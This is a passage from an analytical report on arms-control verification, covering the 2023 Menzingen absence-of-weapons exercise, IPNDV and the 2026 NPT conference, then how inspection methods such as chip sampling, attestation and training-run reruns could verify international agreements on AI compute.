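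Neither side would have to say how many weapons it has or present one for measurement. The initialization problem would not arise, because the host would not claim that any object was a warhead. The inspectors could also read an ordinary radiation count without an information barrier, since an object with no fissile material cannot reveal a warhead's design.

However, the weapons would still exist, and their owners could move them back. Podvig argues that moving them back would be a deliberate and highly visible step, which would make a sudden crisis less dangerous. That seems right, but moving weapons away achieves much less than dismantling them. The method also becomes far more intrusive if a state promises to give up all its weapons, because inspectors might then need access to almost any building in the country.

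### The Menzingen experiment

UNIDIR tested the idea on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence base near Menzingen in Switzerland. The base has 32 hardened bunkers and is similar in area to many active nuclear weapon stores. Six people played inspectors, six played hosts, led by Swiss officers, and six observed. Under the rules, the inspecting side gave at least 24 hours' notice of a visit but named the site only after its team had arrived in the country. The hosts then had to stop any large container or vehicle from leaving.

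The hosts provided a map that divided the buildings into possible weapon stores and "auxiliary" buildings, which they said were unsuitable for storing weapons. The inspectors walked around the site to check the map and found several structures that were not on it. One was a bunker that looked just like the declared stores. The hosts said it belonged to the launch control system and refused to open it, so the inspectors measured its doors, photographed them with an instant camera and recorded a formal challenge.

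They then chose two of the declared stores to search. Under the agreed rules, inspectors could look inside some categories of container but needed radiation measurements for others. The players also tried a few methods that were not in the rules. An inspector partly lifted a pallet with a missile box on it and judged that it weighed less than 100 kilograms, and tapping on containers suggested that they were empty. Podvig found visual inspection surprisingly effective. Such simple checks have an advantage over most of the equipment at Jülich because a host can't easily tamper with an inspector's eyes or ears.

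The radiation tests took place in four other bunkers. Two held empty containers and two held containers with radioactive material, and the inspectors did not know which was which. Their answers could therefore be checked against the actual contents, as in the 1967 field test, but on a very small scale.

| Contents of the container | Reading | Alarm level | Inspectors' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californium, a neutron source | 4,485 neutron counts | Above 28 | Anomaly (correct) |
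| Nothing | 45 neutron counts | Above 28 | Anomaly (wrong) |
| Depleted uranium | 1,744 gamma counts in the uranium range | Above 52 | Anomaly (correct) |
| Nothing | 0 gamma counts in the uranium range | Above 58 | Absence confirmed (correct) |

The wrong result came from a poor measurement of the natural background. The inspectors could not move the containers out of the bunkers, so they measured the neutron background outdoors and counted 13 neutrons in 150 seconds. Such counts vary at random by about their square root, and the rules set the alarm at four times this amount above the background:

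13 + 4 × √13 ≈ 27.4, which they rounded up to 28.

The empty container gave 45 counts. After removing all the sources, the team measured the same bunker again and found about 1.5. Neutrons from the californium in the next bunker had probably leaked through and set off the alarm.

Measuring the background inside the bunker with the container removed and the californium still next door would probably have solved this. The background would have been about 45 and the alarm level about 72, so the empty container would have passed.

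Measuring the background outdoors can also cause the opposite mistake. With no source next door, the bunker's true background would have put the alarm level at about 7. The outdoor background put it at 28, so a heavily shielded object that gave 20 counts would have passed when it should have failed. Podvig's co-authors add that a host could cause this mistake deliberately by hiding a source nearby during the background measurement and removing it afterwards. Testing for absence removes the need to hide the reading, but inspectors still have to worry about who controls the room.

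The gamma test of the other empty container also came close to a false alarm. The detector recorded 130 counts above the background in the range used for plutonium, and 146 would have set off the alarm. The inspectors again could not move the container, and measured the background by turning the detector towards a different wall.

Because of the false neutron alarm, the inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons. An honest host had failed to prove its case, as had happened at Jülich a year earlier. This failure was easier to investigate because the team could measure the bunker again, while nobody could recover the minutes of observation missing at Jülich. In a real inspection, both governments would have considered the report alongside satellite images and other intelligence before deciding whether anyone had broken the agreement.

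The experiment also used satellites, mainly to test whether they could detect a host moving weapons out before the inspectors arrived. The organisers approached six commercial companies, but only two could provide images in the right period, and clouds hid the site for several days before the inspection. A radar image from the evening before showed what may have been a vehicle moving near an auxiliary building. Satellites would miss a lot, but a host would not know when one was taking images, and moving a whole store of nuclear weapons would take several vehicles and many guards.

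Podvig mainly recommends letting inspectors enter any building inside the fence, with sensitive equipment covered, instead of accepting the host's word that some buildings are auxiliary. This would also make a refusal more informative. He argues that inspections rarely catch a violation directly, and that a state's unwillingness to cooperate has usually been the most reliable sign of one. A refusal at a warhead plant is hard to interpret, because even an honest host has many secrets to protect there. An honest host has less reason to keep inspectors out of a store that contains no warheads.

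The experiment shares some limits with the earlier ones. The players followed a script, the Swiss hosts had nothing to hide, and the organisers skipped authenticating equipment and using tags and seals because they thought others had tested these enough. The experiment is good evidence that people can carry out such an inspection in a day, but not that inspectors would catch a determined cheat.

Podvig also suggests how absence checks could lead to dismantlement. A state could gather its weapons at one site, declare how much fissile material was inside and let inspectors guard the perimeter. It would then take the weapons apart in private and account for the material as it came out. Inspectors would not need to know how many weapons there were or what they looked like. But they would not learn whether the declared amount was right until the end, and they could not tell whether the state had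 kept other weapons elsewhere.

IPNDV has become interested in similar methods. Irmgard Niemeyer, who co-wrote an account of the first Jülich exercise, says in the European Leadership Network commentary *10 at 10* (2024) that the partnership wants to study the verification of absence in more detail. It also proposes to pay more attention to options that need neither radiation measurements nor information barriers. This is a change of emphasis for a field that has spent decades on such devices, although Niemeyer expects IPNDV to keep assessing measurement technologies.

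### IPNDV since 2023

After Jülich, IPNDV returned to measuring real nuclear material, with a second campaign in 2023 at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre, where scientists had compared detectors in 2019. Its working groups met in Albuquerque in April 2023 and in Budapest that September, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IPNDV Convenes in Budapest for Working Meeting*. In June 2024 the partners met in Geneva to mark the partnership's tenth anniversary.

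Much of the work in IPNDV's third phase was on paper. The partners applied their methods to the fictional state of Ipindovia, in one case keeping its arsenal at a limit of 500 warheads and in the other reducing it from 500 to zero. They had decided in 2017 that confidence must come from many separate checks, and the European Leadership Network reports that they now expect confidence to build up over a long period. This is sensible, but it offers less reassurance in a treaty's first years, when inspectors have little history to draw on.

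Niemeyer dated the third phase from 2020 to 2025, so it should now be over, and the US Department of Energy describes it in the past tense. Her commentary lists topics for further work, including the disposal of warhead material, but it is not clear whether a fourth phase has begun.

IPNDV's future probably depends on the US government. Bieniawski, in *Third Plenary of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Advances Discussions*, describes it as a public–private partnership between the US State Department and NTI. Other members, including Japan, Australia and Germany, have hosted meetings and exercises. Plant expected Britain to stay involved for as long as the United States did. If the United States withdrew, the remaining members would need a new organiser and would lose much of their access to people who have handled warheads.

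The United Nations offers another route, which depends less on one government. Two UN groups of governmental experts have studied disarmament verification, and both adopted their reports by consensus, the second in May 2023. VERTIC (2025) has since discussed a proposal to make a group of scientific and technical experts on verification a standing subject for UN members to consider.

### No agreement in New York

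In May 2026 the NPT's members ended their Review Conference without a final document, for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, produced four drafts but did not put the last one forward for adoption. The final dispute was over a sentence saying Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States said it had been ready to accept the draft and blamed Iran, while Iran condemned American and Israeli attacks on its territory. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

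The last draft kept a reference to verification, which was not what divided the delegates. But negotiators had removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals and a successor to New START, the US–Russian treaty that limited long-range weapons until 2026. This outcome fits Plant's worry well, because governments found it easier to keep a reference to checking disarmament than to promise to disarm. A supporter could answer that verification is one of the few subjects on which governments still agree, and that dropping it would not have made them disarm.

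Meanwhile, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported increases in both deployed nuclear weapons and stockpiles in its 2026 yearbook, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds that the NPT's members were still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

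Because new treaties are so hard to negotiate, UNIDIR researchers have proposed a way for states to act without one. UNIDIR's *Nuclear disarmament verification* summarises a 2025 study by Tamara Patton and Podvig on "demonstrative verification", in which a state sets out to prove to the world that it is keeping a unilateral promise. The state would publish a detailed procedure, rely on open data and perhaps invite independent observers. Britain could have used something like this for its past cuts, which nobody verified. But the state would choose what to show, so outsiders would learn little about anything it left out.

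Members of the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, are also looking for ways to verify disarmament. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) lists this among governments' aims for the treaty's first review conference. UNIDIR also runs an Expert Panel on Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which is due to present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

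## Managed access applied to AI data centres

Companies train large AI models in data centres, which hold rows of cabinets called racks. Each rack holds servers, and each server holds several specialised AI chips. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips running for months. If states agreed to limit or supervise such training, they would need to check one another's chips. Several researchers have looked to nuclear inspections for methods.

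### What inspectors would check and what hosts would hide

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a host declared took place as described and followed the rules, and that the host did no undeclared computing, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one.

Inspectors visiting a data centre can count the chips, identify their type, note where they are and search the building for others. They cannot see what a chip is computing, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. To check that the chips are being used as declared, inspectors would need other methods, such as recording the traffic between chips or repeating part of the calculation.

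The host's most valuable secret is usually the weights, since anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The host would also want to protect its code and training data. A rival could learn from the number of chips and their cabling how much computing power the company has and how it builds its systems. Many data centres serve outside customers, whose data the operator has to protect, and some serve armed forces. Like a weapons plant, a data centre also has guards and locks, and its owner would rather not reveal the details to inspectors.

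An inspector who saw an open warhead would learn something about its design, but looking at a server reveals nothing about the model weights stored on it. However, the weights can be copied to a storage device or sent over a network cable, so letting inspectors connect equipment is a greater risk to the host of an AI inspection than letting them see the servers.

The law also gives an AI host more freedom than a nuclear host. Article I of the NPT limits what a nuclear-weapon state may show to a non-nuclear-weapon state, but no similar treaty bars a company from showing its model to foreigners. Export controls, privacy law and contracts still limit what it can show, but governments can change these more easily than they can change the NPT.

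### Baker's comparison with nuclear arms control

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the most detailed case for applying nuclear experience to AI. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. He considers only training that needs very large numbers of advanced chips, and assumes those chips will have built-in features that help inspectors, such as an activity log that shows any tampering. He then examines whether each obstacle that came up in nuclear negotiations would be worse for AI.

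Secrecy is one obstacle, because states would have to reveal where their data centres are, and hosts might not want inspectors near sensitive equipment. But nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. States have also accepted inspectors and cameras close to uranium-enrichment centrifuges whose designs are secret. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their shape.

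Cost is another consideration. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres worldwide, not all of them with advanced chips. Inspecting 1,000 sites three times a year would take about as many inspections as the IAEA carried out. Companies have built many more data centres since then, so this is only a rough guide.

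Governments also lack laws and precedents for inspecting AI. But nuclear inspection developed gradually. IAEA inspections at first covered only research reactors, and the agency took decades to gain the power to look for secret sites. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that its members can strengthen quickly when they have the political will.

Baker concludes that, with two preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. The preparations are the limited system and secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. The second was still missing two years later, when Baker and his co-authors wrote that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

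His argument is persuasive about each obstacle separately, but the precedents come from different treaties. IAEA inspectors dealt with many commercial sites, and New START inspectors dealt with military secrets at a few bases. An AI agreement might have to handle both at once. The inspectors in these treaties also mostly counted missiles or accounted for declared material. They did not have to confirm that an object they were forbidden to see had been dismantled, which is what the teams at Kjeller and Jülich attempted. Counting chips resembles the work that inspectors have managed under real treaties, but checking what the chips compute is closer to the work that has gone wrong in exercises.

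Baker also finds that the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. He acknowledges that few attempts to cheat are known, which makes this record less impressive. The IAEA's earlier system missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which used buildings next to those the inspectors visited.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more doubtful about the comparison. They write that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This is a strong objection to agreements about how a model behaves, but a weaker one to agreements about chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. They also point out that private companies lead AI development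 and move quickly, so the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

### How a visit might go

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six would allow challenge inspections, and five would put tamper-proof cameras in data centres.

Proposals for inspecting AI data centres differ in how much access they would require. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests trial inspections of only the largest clusters of chips. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous on-site verification, and the host would have to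 switch off any chips whose use the available methods could not check well enough.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most practical instructions, though for a narrower purpose. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and wants to know whether the chips stay where their buyers said they would. Officials of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, or private auditors it approved, would visit sites to check.

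Before a visit, the company would send a list of its chips with their serial numbers, a map of the racks or the building, delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors would check the identities of those staff, then choose chips at random. They would compare the serial numbers with the list, look for signs that someone had moved a label, and test whether the equipment works. They would photograph what they checked and write a report. AWE's hosts refused to give inspectors building plans in 2010, so some hosts of secret sites would not agree even to provide the documents required before the visit.

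Inspectors also have to stop the host from moving chips to avoid inspection. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the exits and check whatever leaves a room they have not yet inspected. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose that both sides monitor the entrances permanently, as was done at factories under some missile treaties. Inspectors would probably also install their own cameras inside. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of the entrances could be ready in less than two years.

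### Checking 300 chips out of 100,000

Inspectors cannot check every chip at a large site, but they don't have to. Suppose a host declares 100,000 chips, and 1,000 of them are missing or have been replaced with dummies. A chip chosen at random has a 99% chance of being genuine. The chance that 300 chips chosen at random are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors will find at least one problem about 95% of the time:

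1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The result depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing, and hardly at all on the size of the site.

| Chips missing or replaced, out of 100,000 | Chips checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 95% |
| 100 | 300 | 26% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 95% |

Like the randomly chosen seals of 2010, the method catches large-scale cheating much better than small-scale cheating. Missing a small theft matters less for chips than for pits, because a hundred stolen chips are of little use for training a large model, while a single stolen pit could make a bomb.

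The host will want inspectors to open as few servers as possible, but to keep the 95% chance of finding a dummy, inspectors have to take their 300 chips from 300 different servers. This is because a host would probably replace whole servers. If each server holds eight chips, the 1,000 dummies might fill 125 of the site's 12,500 servers, and checking all 304 chips in 38 servers would then find a dummy only 32% of the time. If each of the 300 servers is out of use for an hour, the site loses about 0.1% of a day's computing. That seems tolerable, although a large training run may stall when a server drops out.

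The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every dummy they examine. If they recognise only half, their chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 78%. Checking more chips does not help if the dummies pass every check.

Even when the host is honest, the inspectors' list of chips goes out of date, because chips fail and technicians replace them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or nearly nine a week. If the list is a week old, a check of 300 chips has less than a 3% chance of including at least one replacement. If the list is six months old, about 225 entries are wrong and the chance rises to 49%.

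American export rules already require certain approved data-centre operators to keep inventory logs, but to report only twice a year. Inspectors who relied on the last report could find that it didn't match the chips on site on every second visit, even at an honest site. The daily log would be a better record, but the host writes it, so inspectors would also need to see the failed chips to check it. Baker suggests that sites keep every chip for a minimum time between receiving it and shipping it out. Otherwise a host could explain any missing chip by saying it had left the day before.

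Random selection also works without a visit. Avellar and Grunewald propose that an inspecting government name chips by serial number and require the owner to send them to a nearby embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The inspectors would see nothing of the building, its network or its customers, and a chip's working memory loses its contents without power. A warhead host could not do anything similar. But the method shows only that the owner could obtain the chip quickly, so it is better at detecting chips smuggled abroad than chips hidden nearby.

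### Dummy servers in a warehouse

A US criminal case suggests how an inspection of AI chips can fail. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle servers containing restricted chips to China. The men allegedly placed thousands of dummy servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse after shipping out the real ones (Fortune, 2026).

According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the US Commerce Department was due to check the shipment in December 2025. Before the check, one of the accused and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, then packed the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Prosecutors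 say the dummies deceived the Commerce Department.

If the allegations are true, this case is more informative than most of the mock inspections, because the host really was trying to cheat. The dummies were what Norwegian experts in 2006 called a spoof. They needed no advanced technology and worked because the inspectors relied on labels. Prosecutors also say that surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling, which is a good reason to give inspectors access to recordings from before they arrive.

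Inspectors should find it easier to expose a false chip than a false warhead. They have no warhead of their own to compare, but they can buy the same model of chip and take it apart to see what a genuine one looks like. Many advanced chips also contain a unique secret key. An inspector can send such a chip a random message, and only the chip with the right key can reply correctly. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a quick check and this exchange, called attestation, for confirmation. The initialization problem therefore looks largely solvable for chips.

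Attestation has weaknesses too. A dummy could forward the message over a network to the real chip elsewhere, so inspectors would have to disconnect the server from everything except their own equipment. A government might also distrust keys that a company in a rival country had put into the chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on a chip's built-in features.

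### Escorts, covers and seals in a server room

Escorts can work much as they did in the nuclear exercises, but they would have to pay more attention to what inspectors handle than to what they look at. At Jülich in 2022, the hosts connected a storage device belonging to the inspectors to a terminal without checking it. At an AI company, the same mistake could let someone steal a model. The host would therefore have good reason to ban visitors' electronics from the server rooms, as the Norwegian hosts did in their high-security area.

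Covering equipment should cause less trouble in data centres than it did in the mock warhead inspections. The host can cover cables, screens and customers' names, and uncover only the servers the inspectors choose, since their serial numbers reveal little. But a covered rack could hold undeclared chips, just as a covered tool in Norway might have hidden plutonium.

Inspectors could check a host's claims about a covered rack by metering the electricity it draws. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly one kilowatt per chip. If the host says that the rack only stores data but it draws 40 kilowatts, it may be running about 40 chips. The host could switch them off during the visit, so the meter would have to stay after the inspectors leave.

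The comparison is weakest for instruments that the host controls, which in a data centre would include the company's inventory database and the screens that show what its chips are doing. Inspectors who rely on them are in much the same position as the visiting scientists in the 1967 field test, who missed every deception in a laboratory the host had equipped. Inspectors therefore have good reason to install their own cameras, or to use equipment that neither side has to take on trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such instrument, placed on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The host will worry about what inspectors' equipment might send out. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors have addressed a similar worry by using cameras that do not transmit live pictures.

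Seals on a warhead container may have to last only until the next inspection step, and nobody has a routine reason to break them, whereas technicians regularly open servers. At a site with 100,000 chips, the nearly nine chip replacements a week would break up to nine seals, and other repairs would break more. Someone would have to witness or record each repair and fit a new seal, which would be a permanent job. Operators also add and remove racks, so a floor plan that inspectors checked one month may be wrong the next.

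A broken seal on a server does less damage than the gap in custody at Jülich, because inspectors can return and test the same chips again. But they could not tell what the chips had computed in the meantime. Seals are therefore more useful for an agreement about where chips are than for one about how a company uses them.

The inspector station needs the least change. It would be a room outside the server halls, where inspectors could use hashes, as at Jülich, to check the files the host released to them, provided they had recorded each hash in full.

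### Chips in undeclared places

Inspectors can search a declared data centre for hidden rooms. Baker suggests comparing the building with its plans, watching for construction and putting cameras in areas that should contain no servers. Neither these measures nor sampling more chips would reveal a data centre the host has not declared, so inspectors need different evidence to find one.

If dangerous models come to need fewer chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but located the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so an organised search by governments would find more. But satellites may miss sites that use less than 10 megawatts, and the 1,000 missing chips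 in the sampling example would need about 1 megawatt.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements about two data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, did not match satellite images. Satellites can therefore test some declarations even when they cannot find every secret site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the possibility of hiding chips under the sea, but says it is unclear whether anyone could build such sites on the scale needed to train leading models.

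Tracking new chips from the factory would help more, because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this tracking works, inspectors need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. That search would be difficult, because the owners of hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of existing chips are unknown.

### Has anyone inspected an AI data centre?

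No one appears to have publicly held a mock inspection of an AI data centre by December 2026, though a company or government may have held one privately. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the methods among the work still to be done.

The only inspections that clearly resemble these proposals are the US government's checks on exported chips. These checks cover where the chips are, not what anyone trains on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports.

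*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It reports that the most demanding type of AI audit, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample hardware, is not yet feasible. The rating for physical inspection may be optimistic, since the nuclear planners also thought their seals and schedules were ready. A trial would be fairly easy to arrange, because the organisers could use real chips, whereas the nuclear exercises needed cobalt or californium as stand-ins. They could hide some dummy chips among the real ones and count how many the inspectors found.

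AI companies have accepted a more limited kind of outside scrutiny. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies and President Donald Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the results. The controls cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, and models that break into other systems.

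Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to hire auditors by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before deciding what the auditors should measure. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish.

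Each company will hire its own auditors, whereas in the nuclear exercises Luvania chose the inspectors it sent to Torland. The auditors will assess a company's safety controls, and Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no site visits or chip counts. Amazon and Microsoft, which run many of the largest data centres, are not among the six companies. An auditor may still learn things about a model that no one could learn by visiting a server room, and the companies will gain some practice in showing sensitive work to outsiders. But a foreign government could not use the accord to find out how many chips an American company was using, or for what.

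## Checking an AI training run without seeing the model

A count of chips shows how much computing a host could do. An agreement on AI might also limit how much computation goes into one model, restrict what data the model learns from, or ban some kinds of training. The evidence of whether the host complies is in its own files, which no company or government wants to show to a rival.

Training consists of thousands or millions of updates. In each one, the chips process a batch of data and slightly adjust the model's weights. The finished weights don't include a record of these updates, so inspectors need a separate record of the run and a way to test whether that record is true.

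### From a record to a pass or fail

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design that later proposals have built on. During training, the host records a transcript containing the training code and settings, the data in the order used, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals (checkpoints). The host keeps these files but gives the inspectors a hash of each one, as at Jülich, so that they would notice any later change.

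The chips make a second record. Built-in software pauses each chip at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's calculations, and saves a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The timing has to be random because a host that knew it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Inspectors later read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the host must produce a transcript that accounts for each hash.

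The inspectors then choose some segments of the run, each the stretch between two checkpoints. They choose only after they have the hashes, so the host cannot prepare just the segments they will choose.

The check takes place on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. The host brings in the files for the chosen segments. The cluster hashes them and compares the results with the hashes the inspectors hold. It then loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the updates with the recorded data, and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. The inspectors learn only whether the host passed or failed.

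If the transcript passes, the same cluster can check it against the agreement's rules. It can test compliance with a limit on the run's size by multiplying the number of updates by the computation each one takes, and with a ban on certain data by searching the batches. It can also calculate what share of the updates used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a task.

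Researchers had proposed reruns of this kind in 2021 to settle who owned a model. Shavit thinks a treaty needs a stronger version, because a host that trained a banned model has a genuine transcript it could alter, while a thief who claims someone else's model does not. A government might also be willing to spend twice the cost of training to hide the violation. He left open how to make such forgery provably difficult.

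### What 3% of the computation buys

Suppose a host divides a run into 10,000 equal segments and the inspectors pick 300. Rerunning those takes about 3% of the original computation. If the host trained the model on 10,000 chips, a trusted cluster of about 300 similar chips could rerun the segments in about the same time as the original run.

Checking 300 segments gives about a 95% chance of catching a false one if 1% of the segments are false, but only a 3% chance if a single segment is. The odds are the same for checking 300 chips in a data centre.

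That is good enough for a rule about the size of a training run. A host that wants to pass off a long run as a short one has to account for a large change in the weights with too few updates, so it must falsify many segments or leave a suspiciously large jump in one. Shavit suggests that the host disclose how far the weights moved in each segment, which would help inspectors decide which segments to check.

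A rule about data is harder to check by sampling. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that tampering with a single segment could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The cluster could search all the recorded data for banned material, since searching text takes far less computing than training on it. But the search would cover only what the host recorded, so the reruns are still needed to check whether the host recorded everything.

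Storing checkpoints adds to the cost, because the host would have to keep them until the inspectors had finished. Shavit writes that each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. At five terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 50,000 terabytes. He expects hosts to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

### Why reruns do not match exactly

A rerun on a different type of chip usually ends with slightly different weights, even if everyone is honest. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format:

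(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. The format can't represent that number, so the chip rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. In another of the paper's examples, the same short multiplication gives 0 on one type of Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another, because the two add numbers in different ways. Such differences accumulate over a long training run.

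Careful settings can make training repeatable on one type of chip with one version of the software. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), exact repetition is generally not guaranteed on other types of chip or with other software versions. Inspectors therefore have to allow enough tolerance for honest hosts to pass, but if they allow too much, a host can hide real changes within it.

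It would be better to remove the mismatch between results from different hardware. *Verde* (2025) describes a software library whose operations give the same result on different hardware. Badash and colleagues instead worked out exactly how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, then imitated them on an ordinary processor. Their program reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main work of training, and every bit matched in every test. The user has to specify only which chip did the original work. Ordinary processors are much slower at this, so inspectors could check only a small sample of a large run this way. However, each side could use a processor it already trusts.

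### What the prototypes caught

Nguyen and colleagues tested a full checking procedure on very small models, with up to about 500,000 weights. The checker reran ten randomly chosen segments of 50 updates from each training run. It rejected every run in which the trainer had tampered with all the updates or corrupted part of the data. It was less reliable when the trainer had done part of the work honestly and invented the rest.

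| Share of the run that the trainer invented | Invented runs that passed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0% |

These results are close to those expected by chance for ten segments. The checker would need 29 segments to catch 95% of the runs in the first row.

The tolerance was a bigger weakness. The researchers set it by rerunning segments of the checker's own training and allowing ten times the largest error they saw. For one type of network, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a rerun could miss the recorded weights by 84% of the distance they had moved during the segment and still pass. One invented run passed after the checker drew a segment in which only 35 of the 50 updates were genuine. The same type of network also produced all the false alarms, with 4.4% of honest runs rejected.

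The procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model again, mostly because the checker trained a comparison model from scratch. Nobody would accept that for a leading model. However, the reruns provided nearly all the useful evidence and took less than 1.5 seconds. The checker used the comparison model mainly for a statistical test that could hardly distinguish invented runs from honest ones.

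The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact fingerprint of a model's weights before and after every update and immediately replays 1% of the updates. Liu and Sharma worked with language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the 2-billion-parameter model, training with the software took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected almost every case in which someone had added, removed or replaced enough data to affect the model meaningfully.

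This is good evidence that checking can require few resources, although the largest models are hundreds of times bigger, and weaker evidence that a rival government could rely on the result. The checking program runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. That may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they built, but a state would have far more skill and motive to break the program.

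Two pilots on current AI chips were under way in the summer of 2026, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a system to repeat computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a testbed with H100 servers. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Most of the warhead exercises had no such team.

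### A trusted room instead of a trusted box

The trusted cluster does the same job as an information barrier and raises the same question of who could have tampered with it. The British–Norwegian barrier used fairly simple electronics that both sides could inspect, while a rerun needs advanced AI chips with billions of transistors. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful. It includes a mutually verified data centre in a scheme that, by its estimate, states could have within a few years if they made a serious effort.

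Baker and colleagues describe one way to build such a centre, in which the inspectors and the host divide the work of securing it. The inspectors supply, guard and operate the chips, so they have reason to believe the result. The host guards the surrounding room, supervises the operators, searches them as they leave, blocks radio signals and limits how much information goes out.

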